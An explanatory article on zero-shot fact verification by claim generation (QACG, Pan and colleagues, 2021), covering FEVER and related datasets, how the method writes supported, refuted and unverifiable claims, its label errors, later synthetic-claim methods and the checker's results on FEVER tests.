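# William Yang Wang and colleagues on zero-shot fact verification by claim generation

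## What a fact checker has to learn, and why labelled claims are scarce

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. It is part of automated fact-checking, a branch of natural language processing that aims to help journalists and moderators, who face more doubtful claims than they can check by hand. Researchers made fast progress after 2018 by training large neural networks on FEVER, a dataset of more than 100,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia and labelled against it. Most other subjects had no dataset of that size.

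In *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to do without human labels by having a program write the training claims. Their method, QACG (Question Answering for Claim Generation), turns passages into questions and answers, then turns these into claims. Liangming Pan, the first author, and Min-Yen Kan worked at the National University of Singapore, and Wenhu Chen, Wenhan Xiong and William Yang Wang at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Wang, the last author, had been building fact-checking datasets since 2017.

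### A claim, a passage and three labels

Pan and colleagues define a fact verification model as a function F that takes a claim C and a piece of evidence P and returns a label Y:

F(C, P) = Y, where Y is one of {supported, refuted, NEI}

NEI is short for "not enough information". One passage in their paper lists rankings of Budapest, among them Forbes's description of the city as the seventh most idyllic place to live in Europe. Three claims about it show the three labels:

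- Supported: Budapest ranks 7th among idyllic places to live in Europe.
- Refuted: Budapest ranks 11th among them.
- NEI: Budapest is the capital of Hungary.

The correct label for this pair is NEI because the passage contains nothing about capitals, even though Budapest is the capital of Hungary. The same claim would be labelled supported if it were paired with the opening lines of an encyclopedia entry on Hungary. Sources can also contradict each other. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) found one Wikipedia page that ranked Pakistan's GDP 41st and another that ranked it 42nd, so one page supports a claim that the other refutes. They did not use "true" and "false" as labels because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting.

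The hardest distinction is between refuted and NEI. Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to label the claim that Shakira is Canadian as NEI when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. That sentence might seem to refute the claim, but a person can hold two citizenships, and annotators were supposed not to use their own knowledge of the world.

Wang had earlier tried a version of the task without evidence. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements, mostly from US politics, that editors at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". The largest earlier dataset from fact-checking sites that Wang discusses had 300 items. A model had to predict the rating from the wording alone or from the wording plus details such as the speaker's party and job. The best text-only network got 27.0%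 of the test statements right, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common rating. Adding all the speaker details raised the figure to 27.4%. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) later listed 34.5% as the best text-only result its author could find. Accuracy is low partly because six ratings are harder to tell apart than three labels, but the wording of a political statement also seems to carry little information about its truth. The dataset, known as LIAR, included PolitiFact's written justifications, but Thorne and colleagues point out that they were not in a form a machine could use.

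### How annotators built FEVER

FEVER supplies the evidence that LIAR's experiments lacked. To build it, Thorne and colleagues took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and gave them to 50 annotators. The annotators, all native speakers of US English trained by the researchers or experienced colleagues, worked in two stages.

In the writing stage, an annotator saw one sentence and wrote claims from it, each about a single fact. The annotator then altered each claim in up to six ways: rephrasing it, negating it, swapping in something similar, swapping in something dissimilar, making it more specific, or making it more general. For instance, a similar swap turns "Barack Obama toured the UK" into a claim that he visited France. At first, most annotators found it hard to negate a claim without adding "not", so the designers changed the interface to discourage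 this. A model trained on such claims can learn to connect "not" with the refuted label and ignore the evidence.

In the labelling stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence searched Wikipedia introductions for evidence. They chose one of the three labels and, for supported and refuted claims, marked the sentences that justified it. The guidelines advised spending at most two to three minutes on each claim. Five people independently labelled a sample of claims, with a Fleiss κ of 0.68, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

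The training portion of FEVER holds 80,035 supported, 29,775 refuted and 35,517 NEI claims, as Pan and colleagues count it. Thorne and colleagues give 35,639 for NEI, a negligible difference. More than half the training claims are supported and only a fifth are refuted. NEI claims come without evidence sentences because the annotators found none to mark, so anyone who trains a three-label checker on FEVER has to find passages for those claims another way, such as by searching for related sentences.

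### What labels cost outside Wikipedia

At two minutes a claim, labelling all 185,445 claims in FEVER would take about 6,200 hours, and writing them takes more time. FEVER is also an easy case, because the claims are short, the evidence all comes from one encyclopedia, and annotators don't need a degree.

Paying crowdworkers by the piece can keep the price of labelled claims down when the claims are simple enough. For *TabFact* (2019), a team led by Wenhu Chen and including William Yang Wang asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write statements about Wikipedia tables. Workers earned 9 cents for a plain statement, 15 cents for one that involved counting or comparing rows, and 5 cents for checking a statement. Other workers rewrote true statements into false ones, without simply inserting "not". The resulting dataset has 118,275 statements about 16,573 tables. It has only two labels,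 because workers agreed poorly on a neutral label and confused it with refuted. The team tested two kinds of checker. One gave a language model the table as text, and the other searched for a short program, built from operations such as counting or taking a maximum, whose output decides the verdict. The two reached similar accuracy, far below that of people.

Real claims from the news cost more to label. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) started from 8,000 articles by professional fact-checkers. One annotator rewrote each claim to make sense on its own. A second broke the check into questions, answered them from web pages and chose a verdict. A third gave a verdict from those answers alone, and if the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work. The team discarded claims on which the verdicts still differed, which left 4,568. The crowdworkers cost €40,835, or nearly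 €9 per remaining claim, even though journalists had already done the original investigating. The dataset also needed a fourth label, for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

Science requires annotators who can follow a research abstract. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, relied on language-processing experts and on undergraduate and graduate students in the life sciences, and produced 1,409 claims. They labelled each claim against individual abstracts, because an overall verdict on a scientific claim would take a systematic review by a team of experts. Their training portion has 809 claims. For comparison, the better of the two classifiers that Thorne and colleagues tested on FEVER gave unstable results with fewer than 6,000 training examples. (Later pretrained models need fewer.)

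In medicine, even experts may not produce usable labels. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, gave five clinical experts the same five health claims from Reddit, each with ten abstracts of randomised trials. In 20 of the 25 judgments, the expert found no relevant abstract. Agreement on the verdict given the evidence was very low (κ = 0.12), though the team warns against generalising from five claims. Part of the disagreement came from claims that the experts read in different ways, such as a remark that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", and paying experts more would not fix this.

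The sizes of the available datasets reflect these difficulties. The collection in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (Pan, Zhang and Kan, 2023) includes 145,327 training claims from FEVER, 8,370 from a public-health dataset, 3,268 from a set of forum claims about COVID-19, and 868 from its version of the science dataset. Developers still generate claims to fill such gaps. *FISCAL* (2025) describes a financial-document checker trained on synthetic claims. *SynClaimEval* (2025) covers synthetic training claims for long documents and reports that human annotators agreed with at least 97% of the automatic labels of each type.

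### Natural language inference as a source of labels

Many labelled examples already existed for an older task, natural language inference (NLI), which is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) published 570,152 labelled pairs. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", it follows that there are animals outdoors (entailment), it might be true that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and it cannot be true that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). When the premise is treated as evidence and the hypothesis as a claim, entailment becomes supported, contradiction becomes refuted, and neutral becomes NEI. Pan and colleagues use this mapping for one of the baselines they compare with QACG.

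NLI matches fact checking less closely than it seems to. The premises in this corpus are photo captions, and its writers assumed that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" therefore contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean", even though the sentences could be about two different boats. A fact checker deals with named people and places, and usually with longer evidence. Thorne and colleagues ran a ready-made NLI model on FEVER claims with the correct evidence supplied and got 38.5% accuracy, when random guessing gets about 33%. The same kind of model reached 80.8% or 88.0% after training on FEVER, depending on how they picked passages for the NEI claims. That was a 2018 model and newer ones transfer better, but the gap explains why people wanted training claims made for fact checking.

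### Turning a language model into a checker

The checkers in the 2021 paper are pretrained language models with a small addition. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is the standard example. Its pretraining needs no human labels. The developers selected 15% of the word pieces in a large body of books and Wikipedia text, masked most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides.

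Fine-tuning then adapts the network to a task with labelled examples. For fact verification, the input is the claim and the evidence, joined into one sequence by a separator. The network condenses the pair into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT. One new layer turns the vector into three scores, one per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training raises the probability of the correct label. The new layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights and the rest of the network has 110 million, and fine-tuning adjusts them all. RoBERTa is BERT with a better training procedure. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT had been trained far too little.

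A classifier of this sort picks a label and cannot write a sentence, so QACG uses BART, a model that takes in text and produces text, for writing. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, pretrained the model by damaging documents (deleting words, blanking out stretches of text, shuffling sentences) and having it restore the original. With suitable examples, the model can be fine-tuned to summarize a passage or write a question about it.

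### Precision, recall and macro F1

Accuracy, the share of correct labels, misleads when one label dominates. In AVeriTeC's development set, 61% of the claims are refuted, so a program that always outputs "refuted" scores 61%. *ClaimCheck* (2025) includes a comparison in which the language model GPT-4o scored 53.2% without any evidence.

Precision and recall look at one label at a time. For the label "refuted", let TP be the number of refuted claims that the checker labels refuted, FP the number of other claims that it wrongly labels refuted, and FN the number of refuted claims that it misses. Then:

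precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. For example, a checker is given ten claims, of which six are supported, two refuted and two NEI. It labels all six supported claims, one refuted claim and one NEI claim correctly, but labels the other two "supported".

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
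|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Refuted | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.67 |
| NEI | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is 0.80 and macro F1 is 0.73. A checker that labelled every claim "supported" would have an accuracy of 0.60 but a macro F1 of only 0.25, because its F1 would be zero on two of the three labels.

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) documents that some papers compute "macro F1" differently, by averaging precision and recall over the labels and then combining the two averages. In the example, that gives 0.77. One row of results in Pan and colleagues has an F1 below both its precision and its recall, which is possible only if F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores.

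### Zero-shot and few-shot

In the 2021 paper, "zero-shot" means that the checker trains on no human-labelled claims, although the BART models behind QACG learned from questions, answers and sentences that people had written. "Few-shot" means that the checker also trains on a small number of human-labelled claims, as few as 50 per label in one experiment.

In their 2023 paper, Pan, Zhang and Kan use "zero-shot" more loosely than the 2021 paper does. They call a checker zero-shot if it has seen no labelled claims from the dataset it is tested on, even if it was trained on a large human-labelled dataset from elsewhere. A model trained on all of FEVER and then tested on scientific claims is zero-shot under this definition, but would not be under the 2021 one.

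## Generating supported, refuted and unverifiable claims

Whereas FEVER's annotators labelled claims by searching for evidence, QACG starts from the evidence. A program writes each claim in such a way that the label should follow from how the claim was made, and nobody checks the result before training. Pan and colleagues rest the labels on three assumptions about a passage P, a question Q and an answer A:

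- If P answers Q and A is the correct answer, the claim made from Q and A is supported.
- If P answers Q and A is an incorrect answer, the claim is refuted.
- If P cannot answer Q, the claim is NEI.

Every claim therefore has a passage from the start, which FEVER's NEI claims lack.

### The procedure

Two fine-tuned BART models generate the text. The question generator, G, takes a passage and a phrase from it and generates a question that the phrase answers. The QA-to-Claim model, M, takes a question and an answer and generates a statement.

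Pan and colleagues trained G on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a span of text from the passage. SQuAD's creators meant it for training machines to answer questions, but Pan and colleagues used it in reverse, with the passage and the answer as input and the question as output. They trained M on QA2D, in which people had rewritten SQuAD's questions and answers as statements.

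For a passage P, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Find the named entities in P (people, places, dates, numbers and so on) with an off-the-shelf recogniser.
2. For each entity a, generate a question q = G(P, a).
3. For a supported claim, form M(q, a).
4. For a refuted claim, look up a in Sense2Vec, a set of pretrained vectors in which phrases with similar uses lie close together. Pick one of the five most similar phrases at random as the replacement a′, which should be of the same type as a and share few words with it. Form M(q, a′).
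5. For an NEI claim, take five random sentences from the same Wikipedia article that are not in P, and append them to P. Pick an entity b from the added sentences, generate a question q′ from the longer text with b as the answer, and form M(q′, b). Then pair this claim with P alone.

In the last step, G is given the answer but the checker is not. The claim is therefore fluent and on topic, but the passage paired with it neither supports nor refutes it.

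Pan and colleagues ran this on the 18,541 Wikipedia articles in FEVER's training set and got 176,370 supported, 360,924 refuted and 258,452 NEI claims. The total is around five times the number of claims people had written for FEVER. They drew 100,000 of each type for training. Since one passage can yield claims with all three labels, a checker can't learn to predict the label from the passage alone.

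### The Budapest passage, step by step

In the passage about Budapest's rankings, the recogniser marks "7th" in the phrase about Europe's 7th most idyllic place to live, so a = "7th". G could then generate the question q, "Where does Budapest rank among idyllic places to live in Europe?" M combines q and a into the supported claim that Budapest ranks 7th.

For the refuted claim, the question stays the same, but Sense2Vec replaces the answer with "11th", another ordinal number. M then generates the claim that Budapest ranks 11th. In this case the replacement makes the claim false, because a city has only one position in a given ranking.

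For the NEI claim, the program needs a sentence from elsewhere in the Budapest article, such as one that calls the city the capital of Hungary. If b is "Hungary", q′ might be "Budapest is the capital of which country?" and M produces "Budapest is the capital of Hungary". The program then pairs this claim with the ranking passage alone.

### Questions that the passage does not answer

Most of the difficulty lies in G rather than M. In *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language*, Drchal, Ullrich and colleagues (2023) compared the output of both original models with human-written references using ROUGE-1, a score based on how many single words match. M scored 91.9 out of 100 and G scored 49.9. M mostly rearranges the words it is given. A passage and an answer allow many good questions, so a low score for G doesn't prove that its questions are bad.

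Pan and colleagues asked two workers to judge 100 generated questions. A question passed if the passage answered it and the intended phrase was the right answer. The pass rate was 89.5%, compared with about 63% for NQG++, an older question generator without pretraining. A fact checker trained on claims made with NQG++ was also much weaker.

About one supported claim in ten may therefore have the wrong label, though the sample was small and the true rate could easily be six percentage points higher or lower. Suppose G received "Forbes" as the answer and generated a question about who ranked Budapest as the most liveable city in Central and Eastern Europe. M would turn this into a claim that Forbes did, and the program would label the claim supported, even though the ranking in the passage is the EIU's. Refuted claims are affected too, since they start from the same questions.

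### Replacements that are also correct

A replacement answer can also be correct. Pan and colleagues give the example of "Who is the producer of Avatar?", whose original answer is James Cameron. If Jon Landau replaces him, the "refuted" claim is true, because Landau also produced the film. Pan and colleagues found 2 such cases in 100 sampled claims and left them in as noise. Given this sample size, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

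A larger check on a related method gave a lower figure. *FactKG* (2023) describes a dataset of claims built from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. Its refuted claims were made by random substitution. Two graduate students reviewed 1,000 substituted claims, and both judged 99.4% of them refuted. Substitution can still leave a claim true, as when "Washington, D.C." becomes "America" in a sentence about where the White House is.

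Some replacements produce claims that are false, or at least doubtful, but that the passage doesn't refute. Pan and colleagues print an example without noting this problem. Their passage says that the actress Alia Bhatt won a Filmfare critics' award for best actress for the film *Highway*, and the program labels as refuted the claim that she won the Best Original Screenplay award in *Highway*. The passage doesn't rule out a second award, so the label should be NEI by the standard that FEVER's designers wanted for the claim that Shakira is Canadian. The count of 2 in 100 doesn't include this error, which is likely wherever a question can have several answers (awards, employers, band members). A checker trained on many such examples will learn to treat any different answer as a contradiction.

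Drchal and colleagues changed the replacement step because they wanted training data in English, Czech, Polish and Slovak, and knew of no Sense2Vec for the last three. Their version replaces an entity with another of the same type from the same paragraph. For example, a paragraph on the wreck of the USS Indianapolis mentions the wreck's discovery on August 19, 2017 and the opening of a memorial on August 2, 1995, so the refuted claim dates the discovery to 1995. This is arguably better training material than a phrase from outside the paragraph, because both dates occur in the evidence, so a checker can't simply treat an unfamiliar date as a sign of falsehood.

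With this change, the program produces no refuted claim if the paragraph has no second entity of the right type. Entities in the same paragraph are also often involved in the same event, so swapping them can leave a claim true. One Czech paragraph says that the musicians Bogert and Appice joined forces with Beck to form a group. The program replaced "Bogert" with "Appice" and labelled the result refuted, but Appice did join forces with Beck. Another claim from that paragraph contains a garbled band name, "Appice & Appice", which Drchal and colleagues describe as a typical error when a text has several related entities.

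### NEI claims that are too close or too far

An NEI claim is mislabeled if P supports or refutes it. Pan and colleagues take b from the added sentences but describe no rule against choosing an entity that P also mentions. Drchal and colleagues added a rule that discards any entity that also appears in the source paragraph. A passage can still support or refute a claim in different words, and neither team reports how often this happens.

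Claims can also be too unrelated to the evidence to be very useful for training. One NEI claim generated for the paragraph about the wreck is that the atomic bomb Little Boy was dropped on Hiroshima. The ship's article covers this, but the paragraph contains nothing related to it. A checker could classify such an example correctly just because the claim and evidence share almost no words. A more useful claim, generated from Bhatt's passage, is that she won the Filmfare Award for best actress for the film *2 States*. It names the same person and award as the evidence, so a checker has to detect that the film is different.

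### Why the claims are shallow

Pan and colleagues report that more than 80% of SQuAD's questions are shallow factoid questions, and G learned to generate the same kind. The resulting claims mostly restate one fact from one sentence. People write less predictable claims, such as FEVER's "Slovenia uses the euro". The evidence for it is only that Slovenia entered NATO and the European Union in 2004. QACG could turn that sentence into a claim about the year or about NATO, but it has no step that would bring in the currency, because every answer has to be a phrase in the text.

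A better G would not solve this as long as the answer comes from a single stretch of text. Later methods changed other parts of the procedure.

### Scientific claims

Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, adapted QACG's entity method to biomedicine and compared it with their own model, ClaimGen-BART. They trained ClaimGen-BART on human-written scientific claims to turn a sentence from a paper directly into claims, without generating a question first. They report that it produces significantly better claims than existing methods, but it needs human-written claims for training, which QACG does not.

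For refuted claims they built KBIN, which replaces a term in the claim with related concepts from a medical knowledge base, then uses an NLI model to pick the version that most strongly contradicts the original. They report that this significantly improved the quality of negations too. Substitution remains risky in medicine, because swapping one drug for another can produce a claim that may well be true and that a passage about the first drug can't confirm or refute.

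When KBIN generated the negations, checkers trained on claims from either generator reached up to 90% of the performance of checkers trained on human-labelled claims and evidence. So the entity method produced claims good enough to train a useful checker, without needing any human-written scientific claims.

### Changing the document instead of the claim

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tackled shallow claims in *FactCG*, a paper on detecting language model statements that a source document doesn't support. They counted how many linked facts a checker needs for each claim. In one widely used synthetic training set, 71.0% of claims needed only one fact, compared with 42.6% to 51.1% in real model output, depending on the task.

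Their method first has GPT-4o turn a document into a graph, whose links are short facts that connect two entities. A program picks a chain of three or four links, and GPT-4o writes a claim that mentions every entity in the chain. The claim and the document form a positive example. For the negative example, the claim stays the same and GPT-4o rewrites the document to remove one link. One document might say that a genus of moths lives in India and that India is the seventh-largest country by area, which supports the claim that the moths live in the world's seventh-largest country. If the rewrite removes India's rank, the document no longer supports the claim.

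No model has to judge whether a claim is supported, and Lei and colleagues argue that this keeps the trained checker from being limited by GPT-4o's skill at checking. The labels still depend on GPT-4o, because they are correct only if it wrote a claim that the document supports and then removed every trace of the link.

The best FactCG checker averaged 77.2% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims, across a benchmark of 11 datasets. The same underlying model scored 74.1% with the earlier training data, and GPT-4o scored 75.9%. Lei and colleagues had tuned the checker's decision threshold separately for each dataset. With one fixed threshold, the checker scored 75.6%, slightly below GPT-4o but still good for a model with 0.4 billion parameters.

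They also tested whether the checker combines facts by taking claims that need several sentences of evidence, removing a necessary sentence, and seeing whether the verdict changed. Of the claims it had accepted with the full document, the checker rejected 44.8% after the removal, compared with 37.8% when trained on the earlier data. It still accepted more than half of the claims when their evidence was incomplete.

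The method needs one GPT-4o call per document and two more for each pair of examples, so it costs more than running two BART models. Unlike QACG, it also doesn't distinguish refuted claims from unverifiable ones. The checker has only two labels, grounded and ungrounded, and the negatives correspond to NEI because deleting a fact from a document leaves a claim unsupported without contradicting it.

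### Large language models as writers and judges

A current large language model can produce all three kinds of claim from a prompt, without a question generator or phrase vectors. In *SynClaimEval*, GPT-4o summarises a long document and writes claims that the document supports. It then makes two altered versions of each claim, one with a plausible detail that can't be confirmed from the document and one with an error that the document contradicts. Three annotators checked 540 claims and agreed with 97.22% of the supported labels, 97.77% of the unverifiable ones and 99.16% of the contradictory ones.

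These figures are much better than QACG's 89.5%, but the two measure different things. QACG's raters judged questions, while these annotators confirmed or rejected a label they could already see. GPT-4o's judgements of the same kind of data were less favourable. It accepted 96% to 100% of the labels on negated claims, but only 76% to 96% on claims with a swapped entity or relation and 72% to 86% on claims with a reversed cause or argument. The figures don't show whether the rejected labels were wrong or GPT-4o misjudged them.

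Clean labels did not guarantee a better checker. On a benchmark of long financial documents, training on a single type of synthetic claim changed the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, from 0.55 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 0.66 to between 0.60 and 0.62. Llama scored highest, at 0.65, when trained on a mixture of synthetic types and human-written NLI examples. Training on both contradictory and unverifiable errors usually helped more than training on unverifiable ones alone, which supports generating both, as QACG does.

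In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) labelled claims by comparing them with retrieved articles, rather than by how the claims were made. GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each of a million biomedical articles, one that the article might support and one that it might refute. A search engine then found ten related articles for each claim, and a panel of language models voted on whether each article supported it. One claim, based on a study of liver transplants, was that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss more than an alternative. The search returned a different study that found the opposite, so the claim became a refuted example without being altered. Medical fact checkers meet similar contradictions in practice.

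The panel's verdicts matched a human consensus in 87 of 100 cases on three labels, while the individual annotators matched it in 73 to 78. Jin and colleagues trained two models with three billion parameters on 1.5 million such examples, and the models' average accuracy on five biomedical datasets rose from about 0.51 to 0.73, level with GPT-5. The method requires models that can already do the task well, which nobody had in 2021, and uses their output to train smaller models to do it.

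The quality of generated claims can also vary by language. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), native speakers rated 87% of English, 91% of Chinese and 88% of Spanish claims as good, but only 66% of Hindi ones. Some complaints about the Hindi claims concerned a phrase that the researchers later decided was acceptable.

### The release of the generated claims

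A program that writes refuted claims produces plausible falsehoods, some of them about real people such as Bhatt. Pan and colleagues raise this problem in their paper's ethics section, where they "advise against releasing generated claims for public use", especially on public websites, where crawlers might collect them and other systems might later use them as fact. They write that they will "release the model code but not the output", and that others can rerun the code to repeat the experiments.

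The paper's published record links to a code repository, where Pan and colleagues do provide the output, in a cloud folder with "the full set of our generated claims" for users to download before training a checker. The repository gives no reason for the change. The released code generates questions with a T5 model instead of the paper's BART and picks replacements at random, so anyone who reruns it will get different claims. One practical argument for the download is that it makes the experiments easier to repeat. If the folder holds everything the paper counts, it also makes more than 300,000 deliberately false statements publicly available.

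## Training the checker and testing it on FEVER

QACG generates claims to train checkers, so its main test is how well those checkers do on claims that people wrote. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters, and the smaller BERT-base on the 100,000 generated claims per label. They trained each model for five passes through its data and kept the version from the best pass. For comparison, they also fine-tuned both models on FEVER's human-labelled training claims.

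### Three tests, one of them symmetric

In all three tests, the checker receives the evidence along with the claim and doesn't have to search for it.

- The two-label test has 6,666 supported and 6,666 refuted claims from FEVER, with the evidence sentences that annotators marked. Checkers for this test trained on supported and refuted claims only.
- The three-label test adds 6,666 NEI claims. FEVER has no evidence for these, so Pan and colleagues used an existing retrieval system to find related sentences.
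- FEVER-Symmetric has 710 supported and 710 refuted pairs of claim and evidence.

The third test exists because a model can often guess a FEVER claim's label from the claim alone. Annotators had habits, such as adding "not" to make a claim false, that a model can learn to recognize. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, trained and tested on FEVER claims without evidence, got 79.1% right with two labels and 61.5% with three, compared with 92.2% and 88.9% when it also had the evidence.

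*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) introduced FEVER-Symmetric to make such guessing useless. One FEVER claim is that Penguin Books is a publishing house founded in 1930, which the evidence refutes by giving the year as 1935. To make this example symmetric, one would write a second claim with the year 1935 and a second evidence sentence with the year 1930. The two claims and two evidence sentences form four pairs. Each claim is supported in one pair and refuted in another, so a checker that ignores the evidence gets exactly half the pairs right, even if it has memorized the real founding year.

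### The scores and the baselines

The table gives macro F1 for each method in Pan and colleagues' main experiment.

| Method | Symmetric | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 52.7 | 55.6 | 35.3 |
| NLI transfer (BERT-base) | 58.7 | 61.8 | 40.7 |
| Language model as fact checker (BERT-base) | 67.8 | 70.2 | 49.8 |
| QACG, BERT-base | 72.9 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
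| QACG, RoBERTa-large | 77.1 | 78.1 | 62.6 |
| Human labels, BERT-base | 81.2 | 92.6 | 85.6 |
| Human labels, RoBERTa-large | 85.5 | 95.1 | 87.8 |

The perplexity baseline relies on the idea that a language model assigns low probability to false claims. Pan and colleagues ranked the test claims by how improbable they were under GPT-2, then labelled the most improbable third refuted, the least improbable third supported and the rest NEI. This method doesn't use the evidence, and it works only if the labels are known to be equally common.

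For NLI transfer, Pan and colleagues applied a BERT-base model to the test claims after training it on MultiNLI, which has 433,000 sentence pairs from fiction, letters and other sources. The remaining baseline masks a named entity in the claim and has BERT fill the gap using what it learned in pretraining, and the NLI model then produces the verdict. They wrote their own version of this method because no code for it was public.

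QACG beats all of these baselines, but its largest margins come partly from using a larger model. When both use BERT-base, QACG leads the best baseline by 5.1 points on Symmetric, 3.9 in the two-label setting and 6.1 in the three-label setting.

The abstract describes an improvement "from 50% to 77%", where 50% is the score of random guessing on Symmetric, so the comparison is with having no checker at all. The gap to human labels on the three-label test is 87.8 − 62.6 = 25.2 points, not 15.2 as the paper's text states. The 17.0 points given for the two-label test are correct.

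### Does the checker read the evidence?

QACG's scores on the two ordinary tests, 78.1 and 62.6, are almost the same as the 79.1% and 61.5% that RoBERTa reached without evidence. The measures differ slightly, and that RoBERTa model was trained on human labels, but these two tests alone can't show that a QACG checker does more than react to the claim's wording. The Symmetric test can show this, because a checker that ignored the evidence would score about 50 on it, and the QACG checker scores 77.1.

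The QACG checker scores 1.0 point lower on Symmetric than on the two-label test, while RoBERTa trained on human-labelled claims scores 9.6 points lower. For BERT, the drops are 1.2 and 11.4 points. Pan and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to the wide range of generated claims. Another plausible and simpler explanation is that the same model writes the supported and refuted claims from the same questions, so their wording differs less than when people write claims to be true or false.

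The exact size of the QACG loss is uncertain. A separate experiment with what appears to be the same set-up gave a Symmetric score of 76.1, and with 1,420 pairs, chance can move a score by about two points either way. The difference between QACG's loss and those of the human-labelled models is too large for chance to explain, though those models still score higher than QACG on Symmetric.

Other researchers found that models trained on human labels did far worse on this test. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists BERT-base at 85.6% on FEVER's development set and 55.1% on Symmetric, where Pan and colleagues report 81.2%. Training with a third label or using a different version of the test might explain some of the difference, but 26 points is a large gap. Compared with the lower figure, QACG with BERT-base beats human labels on Symmetric by almost 18 points instead of trailing by 8.

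### Adding a few labelled claims

Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned the RoBERTa checker, already trained on generated claims, on small numbers of human-labelled claims. With 50 labelled claims per class, it scored 78.6 on Symmetric. RoBERTa trained on those 100 claims alone scored 52.9, barely above chance. Training on generated claims first helped at every amount of labelled data, but it helped less as the amount grew.

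The checker already scored 77.1 before it saw any labelled claims, which accounts for almost all of the 25.7-point difference. The hundred labels added 1.5 points. Pan and colleagues estimate that the generated data is as useful as more than 2,000 human-labelled examples. At two minutes a claim, that would save about 67 hours of labelling, plus the time needed to write the claims. The saving is modest for simple claims about Wikipedia and much larger where only experts can do the labelling.

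The introduction slightly understates the checker's result with 100 labelled examples, giving it as 89.1% of fully supervised performance. In the experiment, the checker scores 78.6 with those examples, which is 90.9% of the supervised score of 86.5 (85.5 in the main table). The 89.1% figure matches the score without any labelled examples, 77.1, divided by 86.5.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

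Bad questions clearly hurt the checker's performance. When Pan and colleagues replaced the BART question generator with the older NQG++, whose questions the passage often didn't answer, the Symmetric score fell from 76.1 to 62.3. They report this as a 22.1% drop, but it is 18.1%; 22.1% would be the increase from 62.3 to 76.1. The two generators also differ in fluency and variety, so wrong labels may not account for the whole difference.

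Pan and colleagues regard shallow claims as the main bottleneck. They read 100 supported and 100 refuted FEVER claims and found that 38% of the supported ones and 16% of the refuted ones need common sense or knowledge from outside the evidence. For example, the evidence that Ryan Gosling has travelled to Chad and Uganda supports the claim that he has been to a country in Africa, and the evidence that Roman Atwood is known for his vlogs supports the claim that he is a content creator. QACG seldom generates claims like these. But they don't report whether the checker's errors fall on such claims, which would test their explanation directly. Part of the advantage of human-labelled models may also come from clues in the wording of human-written claims, which there is no reason to expect in QACG's claims.

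The three-label gap is probably also due to the human-labelled models being trained on the same kind of NEI evidence as they were tested on. According to Pan and colleagues' code page, the NEI claims in both the FEVER training data and the test data come with sentences from the same retrieval system. QACG's NEI claims come with a passage from the same article as the claim, rather than sentences retrieved for it.

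Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, showed that such differences can matter a great deal for scientific claims. They trained the same model several times, changing only the evidence in the NEI examples, and tested it on 54 claims whose evidence was related but, according to human annotators, insufficient. When trained with an empty placeholder as evidence, the model classified none of the 54 as NEI, although it classified every new placeholder example correctly. When trained with unrelated passages, it classified 21.6% as NEI, and with retrieved passages that resembled the claim, 69.1%. QACG's passages are closer to the claim than random text, so a checker trained on them should avoid the worst of these failures, but it may still do poorly on other kinds of NEI.

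All these scores would be lower in practice, because a real checker has to find its own evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by annotators, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. They didn't test on FEVER, where checkers search only Wikipedia, so the gain there may be different.

### How far "zero-shot" holds

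The QACG checker is zero-shot in the sense that it is trained without human-labelled claims. It still depends on a good deal of human work, because people wrote the questions in SQuAD and the statements in QA2D. Both are general resources that a developer can reuse for a new subject.

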